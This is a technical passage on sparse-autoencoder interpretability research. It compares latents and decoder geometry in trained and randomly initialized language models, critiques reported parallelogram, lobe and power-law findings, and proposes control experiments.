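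The re-randomized copies resembled the trained models more closely than the step-0 copies did, especially in the total activation of the latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because weights grow or shrink during training, and re-randomizing preserves their new scale.

### Scores that look alike

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 64 latents per dimension and *k* = 32. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to generate explanations of 100 random latents from each SAE. In a *fuzzing* test, the Llama model then used each explanation to predict whether the latent fired on the tokens marked in a passage.

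On Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained model and its random copies overlapped, while the noise-input version scored near chance. Explained variance, which measures reconstruction, was also generally closer to the trained model's on the random copies than to the noise-input version's, which was often far lower. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change this.

The noise-input version is hard to reconstruct because its input vectors never repeat. By the earlier calculation for frozen decoders, 32 active latents could explain about 42 percent of the variance of pure noise in Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, but only about 11 percent in Pythia-6.9B's 4,096 dimensions. A random copy with one fixed vector per token is easier to reconstruct because the SAE can learn the vectors that recur.

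Random copies of the smallest models scored noticeably lower on fuzzing than the trained versions, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits an older result by Bricken and colleagues, whose interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Dictionary size may help explain why the gap narrowed, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. The SAEs had 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest, and Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the largest SAEs could give every token several latents. However, scores on Pythia-160M stayed stable when Heap and colleagues varied the number of latents per dimension from 16 to 128. Pythia-70M was the only model on which they repeated the experiment with five seeds.

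The fuzzing score also changed little with the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with only two latents per dimension and *k* = 4 reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAE, but its latents were about as easy to explain.

Latents from random copies tend to respond to single words. Examples from Pythia-6.9B include latents whose strongest activations were all on "trainers", "papers" or "small". Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a latent's activation over tokens,

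H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v),

where p(v) is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *v* in its strongest examples. The entropy is 0 for a latent that fires on one token and 2.3 for one that fires equally on ten. In trained models, average entropy rose with depth. In random copies it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so entropy separates the two where the fuzzing score does not. The trained model also had some latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. In the random copies, latents that fired on more tokens generally had worse explanations.

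In a randomly initialized model, even an arbitrary direction could look like a detector for one word. Suppose the vector for "papers" happens to have the largest dot product with that direction. Since every occurrence of the word has a similar vector, the examples with the highest activations will mostly contain "papers", and an explanation based on them will be simple and fairly accurate. The explanation can therefore score well even if the SAE hasn't found a direction that stands out in the activations.

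Language may be especially prone to this problem because single words are both rare and meaningful. Heap and colleagues contrast language with chess, where a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, whose SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from randomly initialized ones.

These scores show that an autoencoder trained on an untrained model can learn interpretable latents. They don't measure how its decoder directions lie relative to one another, so we can't use them to determine whether its dictionary would contain the same clusters or spectrum.

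### Agreement between seeds

A measure based on decoder directions does distinguish a trained model from a randomly initialized one. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed comparison on a randomly initialized GPT-2, keeping the architecture and SAE settings the same. A large share of latents were stable across seeds on the trained model, but the share was much smaller on the random model, where most latents reappeared in almost no other run.

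This held over a wide range of cosine thresholds, so the lower agreement was not due to latents from the random model falling just below the 0.7 cutoff. Automatic explanations did little to reveal the difference, because latents from the random model could still score highly when a language model predicted which passages would activate them.

SAEs trained from different seeds can agree on the same wrong directions because they share settings. The result helps with this problem, because SAEs trained on the random GPT-2 with the same sparsity rule, objective, dictionary size and text did not agree. These settings are therefore not enough to produce stable latents by themselves.

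Dictionary size may partly explain the collapse. Each SAE had 16,384 latents for GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, so it could not give every token its own latent. In a trained model, token vectors can share components, such as one for plural nouns, and different runs can find the same components. Random token vectors have no such components, so many different dictionaries may reconstruct them about equally well. If this is right, a much larger dictionary trained on the random model could be more stable, because each run could then learn the individual token vectors.

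Slow training is another possible cause, since an SAE may take longer to converge when trained on random activations. Tracking the stable share during training would test this.

Stability also concerns individual directions, not their arrangement. Two dictionaries could have clusters of the same size and tightness even if none of their latents matched. The collapse on random GPT-2 is therefore good evidence that learned structure determines the directions of many latents, but it doesn't show whether SAE training tends to create clusters.

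### Leverage in trained and random models

A direction's leverage, or how much of the space it has to itself, depends on how all the directions are arranged. The cross-talk ratio *R* equals 1 when all leverages are equal and rises as they become uneven. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* compares this ratio in two sets of SAEs from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. One set was trained on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model with 576 dimensions, and the other on a randomly initialized copy. Both sets used the same training recipe, data and ten layers, and each SAE has 64 latents per model dimension.

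| Directions | Ratio *R* | Excess over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, various sizes | 1.0000 to 1.0005 | At most 0.0005 |
| SAEs on the random copy, all ten layers | 1.0038 to 1.0065 | 0.0038 to 0.0065 |
| SAE on the trained model, layer 3 | 1.0105 | 0.0105 |
| SAE on the trained model, deepest layer | 1.0319 | 0.0319 |

Layer 3 has the lowest ratio of the ten trained-model SAEs, so the trained and random ranges do not overlap. The ratio varies clearly with depth on the trained model but hardly at all on the random copy. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* concludes that the unevenness comes from what the model learned, not from fitting an SAE.

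The random copy's dictionaries are still measurably different from random directions. Their *leverage dispersion*, the standard deviation of the leverages divided by their mean, was 0.060 to 0.078, compared with 0.005 to 0.020 for random directions. When the spread is small and roughly symmetric, the dispersion and the ratio are connected by

R − 1 ≈ F/(F − d) × (dispersion)².

For the random copy, this predicts an excess of 0.0037 to 0.0062, close to the measured values. For the same number of random directions in the same dimension, the expected dispersion is about √(2/F), or 0.007, which gives an excess of 0.00005. The excess on the random copy is small but roughly a hundred times larger.

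Fitting an SAE to these activations therefore introduces some unevenness. It could come from the SAE recipe, the text or the random network, since none of these is involved when a program draws directions at random. For example, the SAE might learn several similar latents for a frequent word, and these would lower one another's leverage.

### How much of the excess needs learned weights

At layer 3, the trained model's excess is 0.0105, and the largest excess on any layer of the random copy is 0.0065. If the unlearned part of the trained model's excess is no larger than that, at least 0.0040, or 38 percent, depends on learned weights. Subtracting the random copy's smallest excess, 0.0038, instead gives 64 percent. At the deepest layer, subtracting the largest, 0.0065, leaves 0.0254 of the trained model's 0.0319, or 80 percent.

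This subtraction assumes that the two sources of unevenness are independent, in which case their squared dispersions approximately add, and so do the excesses. This may be wrong, because an SAE could distribute its latents differently once the activations contain learned structure. Still, by this estimate, the paper's conclusion is much better supported for the deepest layer than for layer 3, where up to about three fifths of the excess might have appeared even in an untrained model.

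The paper's wider comparison included 40 published matrices (24 SAE decoders and 16 feedforward output matrices). All 40 exceeded random directions of the same number and dimension, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018. Column length does not explain this, because the paper scaled every column to length one before measuring.

However, the lowest of these ratios, 1.0055, falls inside the range for the random SmolLM2 copy. It comes from an SAE decoder; the lowest ratio among the feedforward matrices was 1.0083. That SAE was trained on a different model, so the comparison is not exact, but the overlap shows that an excess over random directions is not enough evidence of learned geometry. Only an SAE trained on a random copy of the same model could show how much of such a small excess depends on learning.

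Among the published dictionaries, the ratio depended much more on the layer than on the number of latents. In Qwen3-8B, it fell from 1.2018 at layer 17 to 1.0178 at the last layer. Pythia-160M dictionaries with 5.3, 42.7 and 85.3 latents per dimension had ratios of 1.0674, 1.0749 and 1.0734. This is further evidence that the activations affect the ratio more than dictionary size does.

Leverage dispersion, however, rose from 0.276 to 0.469 as the Pythia dictionaries widened, although the model and layer stayed the same. Measuring only the ratio would miss this effect of dictionary size. The ratio depends most on latents with very low leverage, while dispersion is also sensitive to a few with very high leverage, so the wider dictionaries probably gained more latents with very high leverage.

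*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* also calculates a number of active features at which a linear readout with a threshold is guaranteed to fail for at least one direction. For all 40 matrices, this number was 4 to 40 lower than for random directions. The calculation uses the same leverages as the ratio, so this result is not independent confirmation.

The comparison with a random copy uses only one pair of models, so the results from the ten layers are not independent. A larger model could behave differently. The results could also depend on how the weights are randomized, as they did for Pythia.

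### Random weights also change the covariance

A random copy lacks the trained model's features, and its activations may also have a much more even covariance. Either change could cause a difference between the two dictionaries. For the leverage ratio, we can estimate how large the effect of covariance could be.

Covariance-matched random directions have uneven leverage even though they contain no clusters. If their participation ratio is PR and *F* is much larger than *d*, a leading-order calculation gives

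R − 1 ≈ 2/PR − 2/d.

This happens because scaling to length one shortens some vectors more than others. A vector that lies along the high-variance axes is long, and scaling it down leaves it with less leverage than average. In 576 dimensions, a participation ratio of about 143 would produce the whole excess at layer 3, and a ratio of about 57 would do so at the deepest layer. Ratios of about 200 to 275 would produce the random copy's values.

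The entire difference between the two sets of SAEs could come from their spectra. This is easy to check without new training, because the eigenvalues of W_dec W_decᵀ give each dictionary's participation ratio. If the deepest trained-model dictionary had a participation ratio near 300, its spectrum would explain only about a tenth of the excess, but if the ratio were near 57, the spectrum would be enough to explain all of the measured excess.

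A more general control uses artificial activations. The experimenter estimates the mean and covariance of the trained model's activations, draws new vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, and trains the same SAE on them. This *covariance-matched surrogate* keeps the anisotropy that the random copy loses but removes the model's individual features. Using both controls gives four informative outcomes for a pattern found in the trained model's dictionary:

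| In the surrogate's dictionary | In the random copy's dictionary | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The pattern needs neither learned weights nor the trained model's features |
| Yes | No | The trained model's covariance is enough to produce it |
| No | Yes | Structure that the text or architecture supplies is enough |
| No | No | The pattern needs learned structure beyond covariance |

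A pattern that depends on the trained model's covariance is still inherited from the model, because the model's weights produced that covariance. But crediting the pattern to the positions of individual features would be a mistake, since the surrogate has none.

Covariance is a less likely explanation for the stability results on GPT-2. About half of the 16,384 latents in the trained model's SAEs were stable, but a normal distribution in 768 dimensions has at most 768 principal axes to distinguish some directions from others. The surrogate would still be worth testing, because many latents could gather around a few dominant axes, but to explain the results it would have to produce thousands of matching directions.

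### Dead latents in both dictionaries

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* acknowledges that the leverage measurements include dead latents. Dead latents don't affect the SAE's output, but they change the leverage of every other latent.

Dead latents can even create an excess where the live latents have none. Suppose half the latents are dead and still point in isotropic random directions, while the live half have 90 percent of their squared length in half of the dimensions. Assume also that each group has even leverage on its own. When the groups are combined, the live latents have 0.81 times the average leverage and the dead latents have 1.19 times, because the live latents are concentrated in the same dimensions. The ratio is then about 1.038, a larger excess than at SmolLM2's deepest layer.

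If a random copy's activations filled the space evenly, its live latents would be spread like its dead ones, and the same number of dead latents would add almost no excess. The contrast between the trained and random models could therefore come from dead latents combined with a change in covariance. The pattern would require the trained model, but it would partly reflect latents the SAE never used.

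Unequal numbers of dead latents would also complicate the comparison. If most latents died on the random copy, its dictionary could be close to isotropic because training had left most directions near their random initialization. Removing the dead latents from both dictionaries and comparing equal numbers of the remaining directions would rule this out.

### Effects that need structured activations

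Training an SAE on a randomly initialized copy of the model can show what training does to random activations, but some effects of training appear only when the activations contain particular relationships. Absorption, for example, requires a specific feature that nearly always occurs with a general one. In Gemma, an SAE's latent for "short" can absorb the direction for words that start with S, but a model with random weights and random embeddings has no such direction.

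If a general concept and two special cases were perpendicular in the trained model, but absorption made the SAE's directions for them cluster, the cluster would disappear when the SAE was trained on a random copy of the model. A researcher using only this test would wrongly conclude that the model, rather than the SAE, had placed the three directions close together. The covariance-matched surrogate would mislead the researcher in the same way, because it also has no features that occur together like this.

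A randomly initialized copy of the model can still reveal absorption when the relationship between the features comes from the text. In ordinary text, "Kong" usually follows "Hong", and a random attention layer adds some of the vector for "Hong" to the activation at "Kong". An SAE could combine the two vectors in one latent. But absorption of this kind involves only relationships between tokens, not the more abstract categories that a trained model may learn.

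Randomizing the model removes the relationships that absorption depends on. To detect absorption among learned features, the experimenter has to preserve those relationships, either by keeping the trained model and changing the SAE's sparsity rule or objective, or by using synthetic data with planted features.

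## Testing three reported structures in decoder geometry

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) made three of the best-known claims about decoder geometry. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, they reported parallelograms among related concepts, groups of latents that fire on the same kind of text and lie close together, and a spectrum that follows a power law and is steepest in the middle layers. They compared the last two findings with null models. They say they have not explained why any of this structure forms.

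### Parallelograms

If the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen", the four points form a parallelogram. If the steps are parallel but differ in length, the points form a trapezoid. Li and colleagues looked for both shapes by computing the difference between every pair of vectors and clustering the differences. Each cluster should then correspond to one relation, such as country to capital.

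Li and colleagues' search among SAE decoder directions "found mostly noise". To find out why, they examined the model's own activations in an early layer, using word pairs with known relations. Most of the expected parallelograms were badly distorted there too. The differences between paired words varied mainly with word length, so the difference between "Switzerland" and its capital didn't line up with the one between "Austria" and "Vienna". The researchers then applied linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the relation labels to find a projection where differences vary a lot between relations and little within them. This made the clusters of differences much tighter and the parallelograms much clearer.

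The positive evidence therefore comes from activations rather than decoder directions, so SAE training can't have created it. The projection could have created it, and Li and colleagues give no null for this result that would rule this out. With *n* word pairs from *C* relations, the differences between paired words vary within relations along at most *n* − *C* directions. If *n* − *C* is less than Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, some projection removes all of this variation and makes the pairs in each relation agree exactly, even if the vectors are random. Fitting the projection on some pairs and measuring others would remove this problem.

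A further problem would remain. Write a country's vector as C + cᵢ and its capital's as K + kᵢ, where C and K are the averages of the two groups. The difference is

(K − C) + (kᵢ − cᵢ).

LDA favours directions where kᵢ − cᵢ is small. That happens if each capital's position varies with its country's, as a real parallelogram requires, but also if neither varies along those directions. If neither varies, all the countries collapse to one point and all the capitals to another, and the parallelogram has no width. An experimenter can test for this by pairing Austria with Bern and Switzerland with Vienna, then refitting the projection. If the wrong pairs fit as well as the right ones, the projection captures only the offset between countries and capitals. Nobody seems to have reported this control for Li and colleagues' result.

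A later search might still find parallelograms in a dictionary, and SAE training could produce them. The combined latents in Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes form one because the step from "blue circle" to "blue square" equals the step from "red circle" to "red square". Parallelograms could also come from the text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier derivation in which they appear in simple word embeddings when a few weakly correlated properties, such as royalty and gender, determine which words occur together.

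### Latents that fire together

For the second claim, Li and colleagues used a layer-12 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an average L0 of 41. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, cut them into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which latents fired in each block. For each pair of latents, they computed the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁· n₀· n·₁ n·₀),

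where n₁₁ counts blocks in which both fired, n₀₀ those in which neither did, and the denominator contains the totals for each latent. Clustering latents by phi gave groups that Li and colleagues call *lobes*. With two lobes, one fired mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. A third lobe mainly split the prose into dialogue and short messages on one side and scientific papers on the other.

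The lobes come from firing alone, so their positions are a separate question. Li and colleagues tested it in two ways:

- They clustered the decoder directions by cosine and measured how well these clusters agreed with the lobes. Real agreement was 954 standard deviations above agreement with shuffled cluster labels.
- They trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction. Its accuracy on held-out latents was 74 standard deviations above that of a classifier given random directions.

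This is strong evidence that position and firing are related in this SAE, but it is less informative about how closely. With 16,384 latents, agreement between shuffled labels varies so little around chance that even a weak relation is many standard deviations above it. By a rough calculation for two equal lobes, 954 standard deviations corresponds to an adjusted mutual information of 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About 64 percent of latents would then fall in the matching cluster, compared with 50 percent by chance. With ten equal lobes, the adjusted mutual information would be about 0.16.

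The nulls also break a link between a latent's position and when it fires. In almost any SAE, position partly determines firing, because a latent's encoder row usually points in much the same direction as its decoder column. Suppose code and prose differ along one axis of activation space. Latents pointing towards the code end will fire more on code, even if their directions are random. If a latent's lobe depended only on which side of the midpoint it lay, a simple classifier trained on 80 percent of 16,384 random directions would assign about 85 percent of the rest to the correct lobe. Li and colleagues could not have seen this effect with their random directions, because they kept the trained SAE's lobes and replaced only the positions.

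An untrained SAE whose encoder is the transpose of its random decoder would be a better null, provided its lobes are computed from its own latents' firing. Isotropic decoder directions would probably still fail the clustering test, since they have no natural clusters. But if the directions match the activations' covariance and the axis between code and prose has high variance, both clusterings would tend to separate directions at one end of that axis from those at the other, making a single elongated cloud look like two lobes. This alternative is untested.

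Absorption is another untested explanation for the lobes. Two latents for different programming keywords may both have absorbed a general "code" direction. Even if they never fire on the same token, they often fire in the same 256-token block of code, so they would count as firing together. But the overlaps in the first-letter experiments were too small to explain whole lobes.

In one comparison across layers, Li and colleagues found that latents with close decoder directions also had higher phi coefficients, but that this relation was weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12. Since the published SAEs for the two layers share a recipe, the difference suggests that the activations affect the relation. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of feature positions from that of covariance or absorption, because those can also change with depth.

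### The power-law spectrum

For the third claim, Li and colleagues computed the covariance of the decoder directions and fitted a straight line to its 100 largest eigenvalues on logarithmic axes. The slope was −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24. At layer 12, the largest eigenvalue is therefore about nine times the hundredth, compared with about three times at the other two layers.

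Li and colleagues use an isotropic normal distribution as their null. For 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, random matrix theory gives a slope of only about −0.03 over the top 100 eigenvalues, so all three dictionaries are clearly anisotropic. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may act as a bottleneck that compresses information into fewer components. The slope alone is weak support for this, because if all 2,304 eigenvalues followed the layer-12 slope, the participation ratio would still be about 1,200, or half the full dimension.

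The dictionary may instead inherit its spectrum from anisotropic activations, regardless of where individual features lie. Li and colleagues' finding that the dictionary's slope was steeper than that of the raw activations does not rule this out, because slope is a poor measure of anisotropy. If one axis carried half of the activations' variance and the rest shared the other half equally, the participation ratio would be only 4, yet the fitted slope would be −0.33, shallower than the dictionary's at layer 12. Applying the same fit to random directions matched to the activations' covariance would test this alternative.

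Li and colleagues measured clustering by estimating the entropy of the decoder directions from nearest-neighbour distances and subtracting it from the entropy of a normal distribution with the same covariance. A larger gap should mean more clustering. The text describes the middle layers as especially clustered, but the figure caption reports a smaller gap there. The printed formula for the normal distribution's entropy lacks a factor of one half before the sum of log eigenvalues. If the code had the same error, it would distort the comparison between layers. Applying the nearest-neighbour estimator to samples from the normal distribution would avoid the formula and cancel much of the estimator's bias.

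Peter and Søgaard (2025) partially replicated this result in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs with roughly 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B's second layer. The decoder eigenvalues again fell off roughly as a power law, with exponents from −0.54 to −0.72, and the larger SAEs had slightly shallower slopes. These slopes are much steeper than the one Li and colleagues reported for layer 0, but the two fits may cover different ranges.

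The fitting range matters because Peter and Søgaard don't compare their slopes with a null baseline. If they fitted all 2,304 eigenvalues, isotropic random directions would have slopes of about −0.33, −0.23 and −0.17 at the three SAE sizes. A sizeable part of each exponent, and the trend towards shallower slopes in larger SAEs, could then arise without learning. Peter and Søgaard also conclude that a small number of directions captures most of the variance, but at their exponents, half the variance would take roughly 270 to 530 axes.

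Even a real power law may not come from training. Paquette and Xiao (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, prove that when normally distributed data with a power-law spectrum pass through random weights and a polynomial nonlinearity, the output keeps the exponent over a wide range, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem requires eigenvalues that fall faster than 1/*j*, which is much steeper than any slope reported here, and it applies to activations, not decoder directions. The result still gives a reason to expect power laws in a randomly initialized model too.

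### A factorial experiment

One experiment could test all three claims. It would train SAEs on the trained model and on randomized copies of it, with at least two sparsity rules and several seeds for each combination. The rules should differ in how much absorption they produce. BatchTopK and Matryoshka would test the claim about lobes better than TopK and BatchTopK, which behave almost alike on real activations. Before measuring anything, the experimenter would remove dead latents and select the same number of live ones from each SAE.

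Let *G* be a geometric statistic minus its average in a covariance-matched null. For model *m*, sparsity rule *s* and seed *r*, it splits into

G(m, s, r) = μ + M(m) + P(s) + I(m, s) + ε(m, s, r).

Here μ is the overall average, *M* the effect of the model, *P* the effect of the procedure, *I* their interaction and ε the variation between seeds. With a trained model T, a random model R and two rules A and B, averages over seeds give

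model effect = ½[(G_TA + G_TB) − (G_RA + G_RB)]

procedure effect = ½[(G_TA + G_RA) − (G_TB + G_RB)]

interaction = (G_TA − G_TB) − (G_RA − G_RB).

The last line shows whether changing the rule has a larger effect on the trained model than on the random one. The table applies the formulas to invented results.

| Origin of the pattern | G_TA | G_TB | G_RA | G_RB | Model effect | Procedure effect | Interaction |
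|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Induced by rule A | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Rule A acting on learned features | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Text, architecture or a shared training rule | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absorption among learned features would produce a pattern like the third row. A researcher who reported only the model effect would attribute 0.15 to the model, even though the pattern vanishes under rule B. In the last row, all the effects are zero and the pattern appears only in μ, so the null model is needed as well as the comparison between cells.

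The interaction is also the hardest to measure. If *G* has a standard deviation of σ between seeds and each combination has *r* seeds, the standard error is 2σ/√*r* for the interaction and σ/√*r* for the model effect. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the model effect therefore takes four times as many seeds. Five seeds per combination would require 20 SAEs per layer, far fewer than the 96 that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2. The random model's weights should also be drawn several times, since one draw could be unusual.

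The statistic differs for each claim:

| Claim | What to measure | Result for inheritance | Result for another origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallelograms | How much better true partners fit than shuffled ones, on held-out pairs of decoder directions | A clear advantage on the trained model under every rule and size | An advantage only in wide dictionaries, where combined latents are common |
| Lobes | Agreement between firing and position, minus that of an untrained SAE with covariance-matched directions | An excess under both rules that survives projecting out suspected parents | An excess that shrinks under the rule with less absorption |
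| Spectrum | Slope and participation ratio, compared with covariance-matched directions | A difference that peaks in the middle layers under every rule | No difference (covariance), or one that depends on the rule or size |

The random copies have their own covariance, so each cell needs its own null. The spectrum claim is about depth, so testing it also requires early, middle and late layers. The closest existing result compares leverage on SmolLM2 and its random copy, but it used one SAE recipe and did not remove dead latents or match the covariance. No published study seems to have run the full design on any of the three claims.

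### Checks outside the dictionary

A factorial experiment still measures decoder directions, so SAE training can affect the result. Experimenters can avoid this by looking for the same relation in raw activations or among directions fitted to labelled examples. For lobes, they could fit one probe for each of many properties of code and prose, then check whether probes for the same kind of text lie closer together. For parallelograms, they could add the average country-to-capital difference to a new country's activation and see whether the model names its capital. For the spectrum, they could examine the covariance of the raw activations, but it's less clear what intervention would test a power law.

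Unlike cosines, interventions also show whether the model uses a pattern. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found a correlation of 0.66 between a latent's cosine match and how specifically removing that latent affected the output. The cosine match therefore accounted for less than half of the variation in specificity.

Researchers have applied these checks most fully to circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) clustered the decoder directions of SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by cosine similarity. For each cluster, they reconstructed activations using only its latents and plotted the results along their principal components. Among 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, one contained the days of the week in order around a circle, and others contained the months and the years of the twentieth century. Seven points can lie around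 a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring rotation and reflection, so a weekday plot has a small chance of showing the right order by accident. Twelve months have almost 20 million possible orders, so an accidental match is much less likely.

Clustering by cosine works only if the SAE covers the circle with many close directions. Engels and colleagues argue that it will, because two directions could cover the circle only by being active together, which the sparsity penalty discourages. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for such crowding in language-model SAEs similar to published ones. Nearest-neighbour cosines were well above those of random directions, but few latents had an extremely close neighbour. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents whose nearest-neighbour cosine was above 0.97, and the live ones among them were not typical latents.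 It therefore seems uncommon in these SAEs for very many latents to cover one shape, though a circle covered by seven or twelve directions wouldn't produce cosines that high.

Engels and colleagues then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and applied principal component analysis to the activations at the day or month token. At many layers, the activations formed a circle in the first two components. This analysis did not use an SAE, so the circle is inherited from the models.

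To test whether the models use it, they intervened on the activation at that token:

1. They fitted a linear probe from the top five principal components to points on a circle, one for each day.
2. They replaced the activation's position on this circle with the position of another day.
3. They set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts, so that the model could not recover the original day from elsewhere.

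In early layers, this intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

They repeated the intervention in the plane identified from the SAE cluster. At layer 8 of Mistral, this raised the new answer's logit (the model's raw score) to 2.01 above the original answer's, compared with 2.58 for the probe's plane. When they applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the SAE's plane still worked, with a difference of 2.32, while the probe's had almost no effect. In this case, the SAE had recovered a plane that the model uses, and it transferred to layer 6 better than the probe's plane, which was fitted with labels.

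The activations also fall between the seven weekday points. For phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", Mistral's activations shifted towards the previous and the next day, respectively. Interventions on Llama in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* showed similar continuity. Decoder cosines did not group the weekday latents in that study, although Engels and colleagues had used them to find their circle. A search by cosine can therefore miss a circle that is present in the activations.

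Where the models got their circles is a separate question. Karkada and colleagues derive them from the statistics of text. Suppose how often two months occur together, relative to their individual frequencies, depends only on the time between them. The table of these values for the twelve months then has rows that are shifted copies of one another, and the principal axes of any such table are sines and cosines. The slowest sine and cosine have equal variance and together trace a circle. If the association decays exponentially with time, at a rate set by σ, the variance along the *n*th pair is proportional to

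1 / (1 + π²n²σ²),

so the first pair has up to four times the variance of the second. The predicted shapes closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a language model. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including one that explains why language models place celestial objects on a sphere.

Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, and the months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate size. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the season, such as those for weather and holidays, which still indicate where each month belongs in the year.

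A circle can therefore come from text statistics and still take part in a computation, or it can go unused in a given task. In small networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on modular addition, keeping only the directions that encode the relevant sines and cosines preserved 94 percent accuracy, while removing them reduced accuracy to 3 percent. GPT-2 also has circles for the days and months, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as guessing would.
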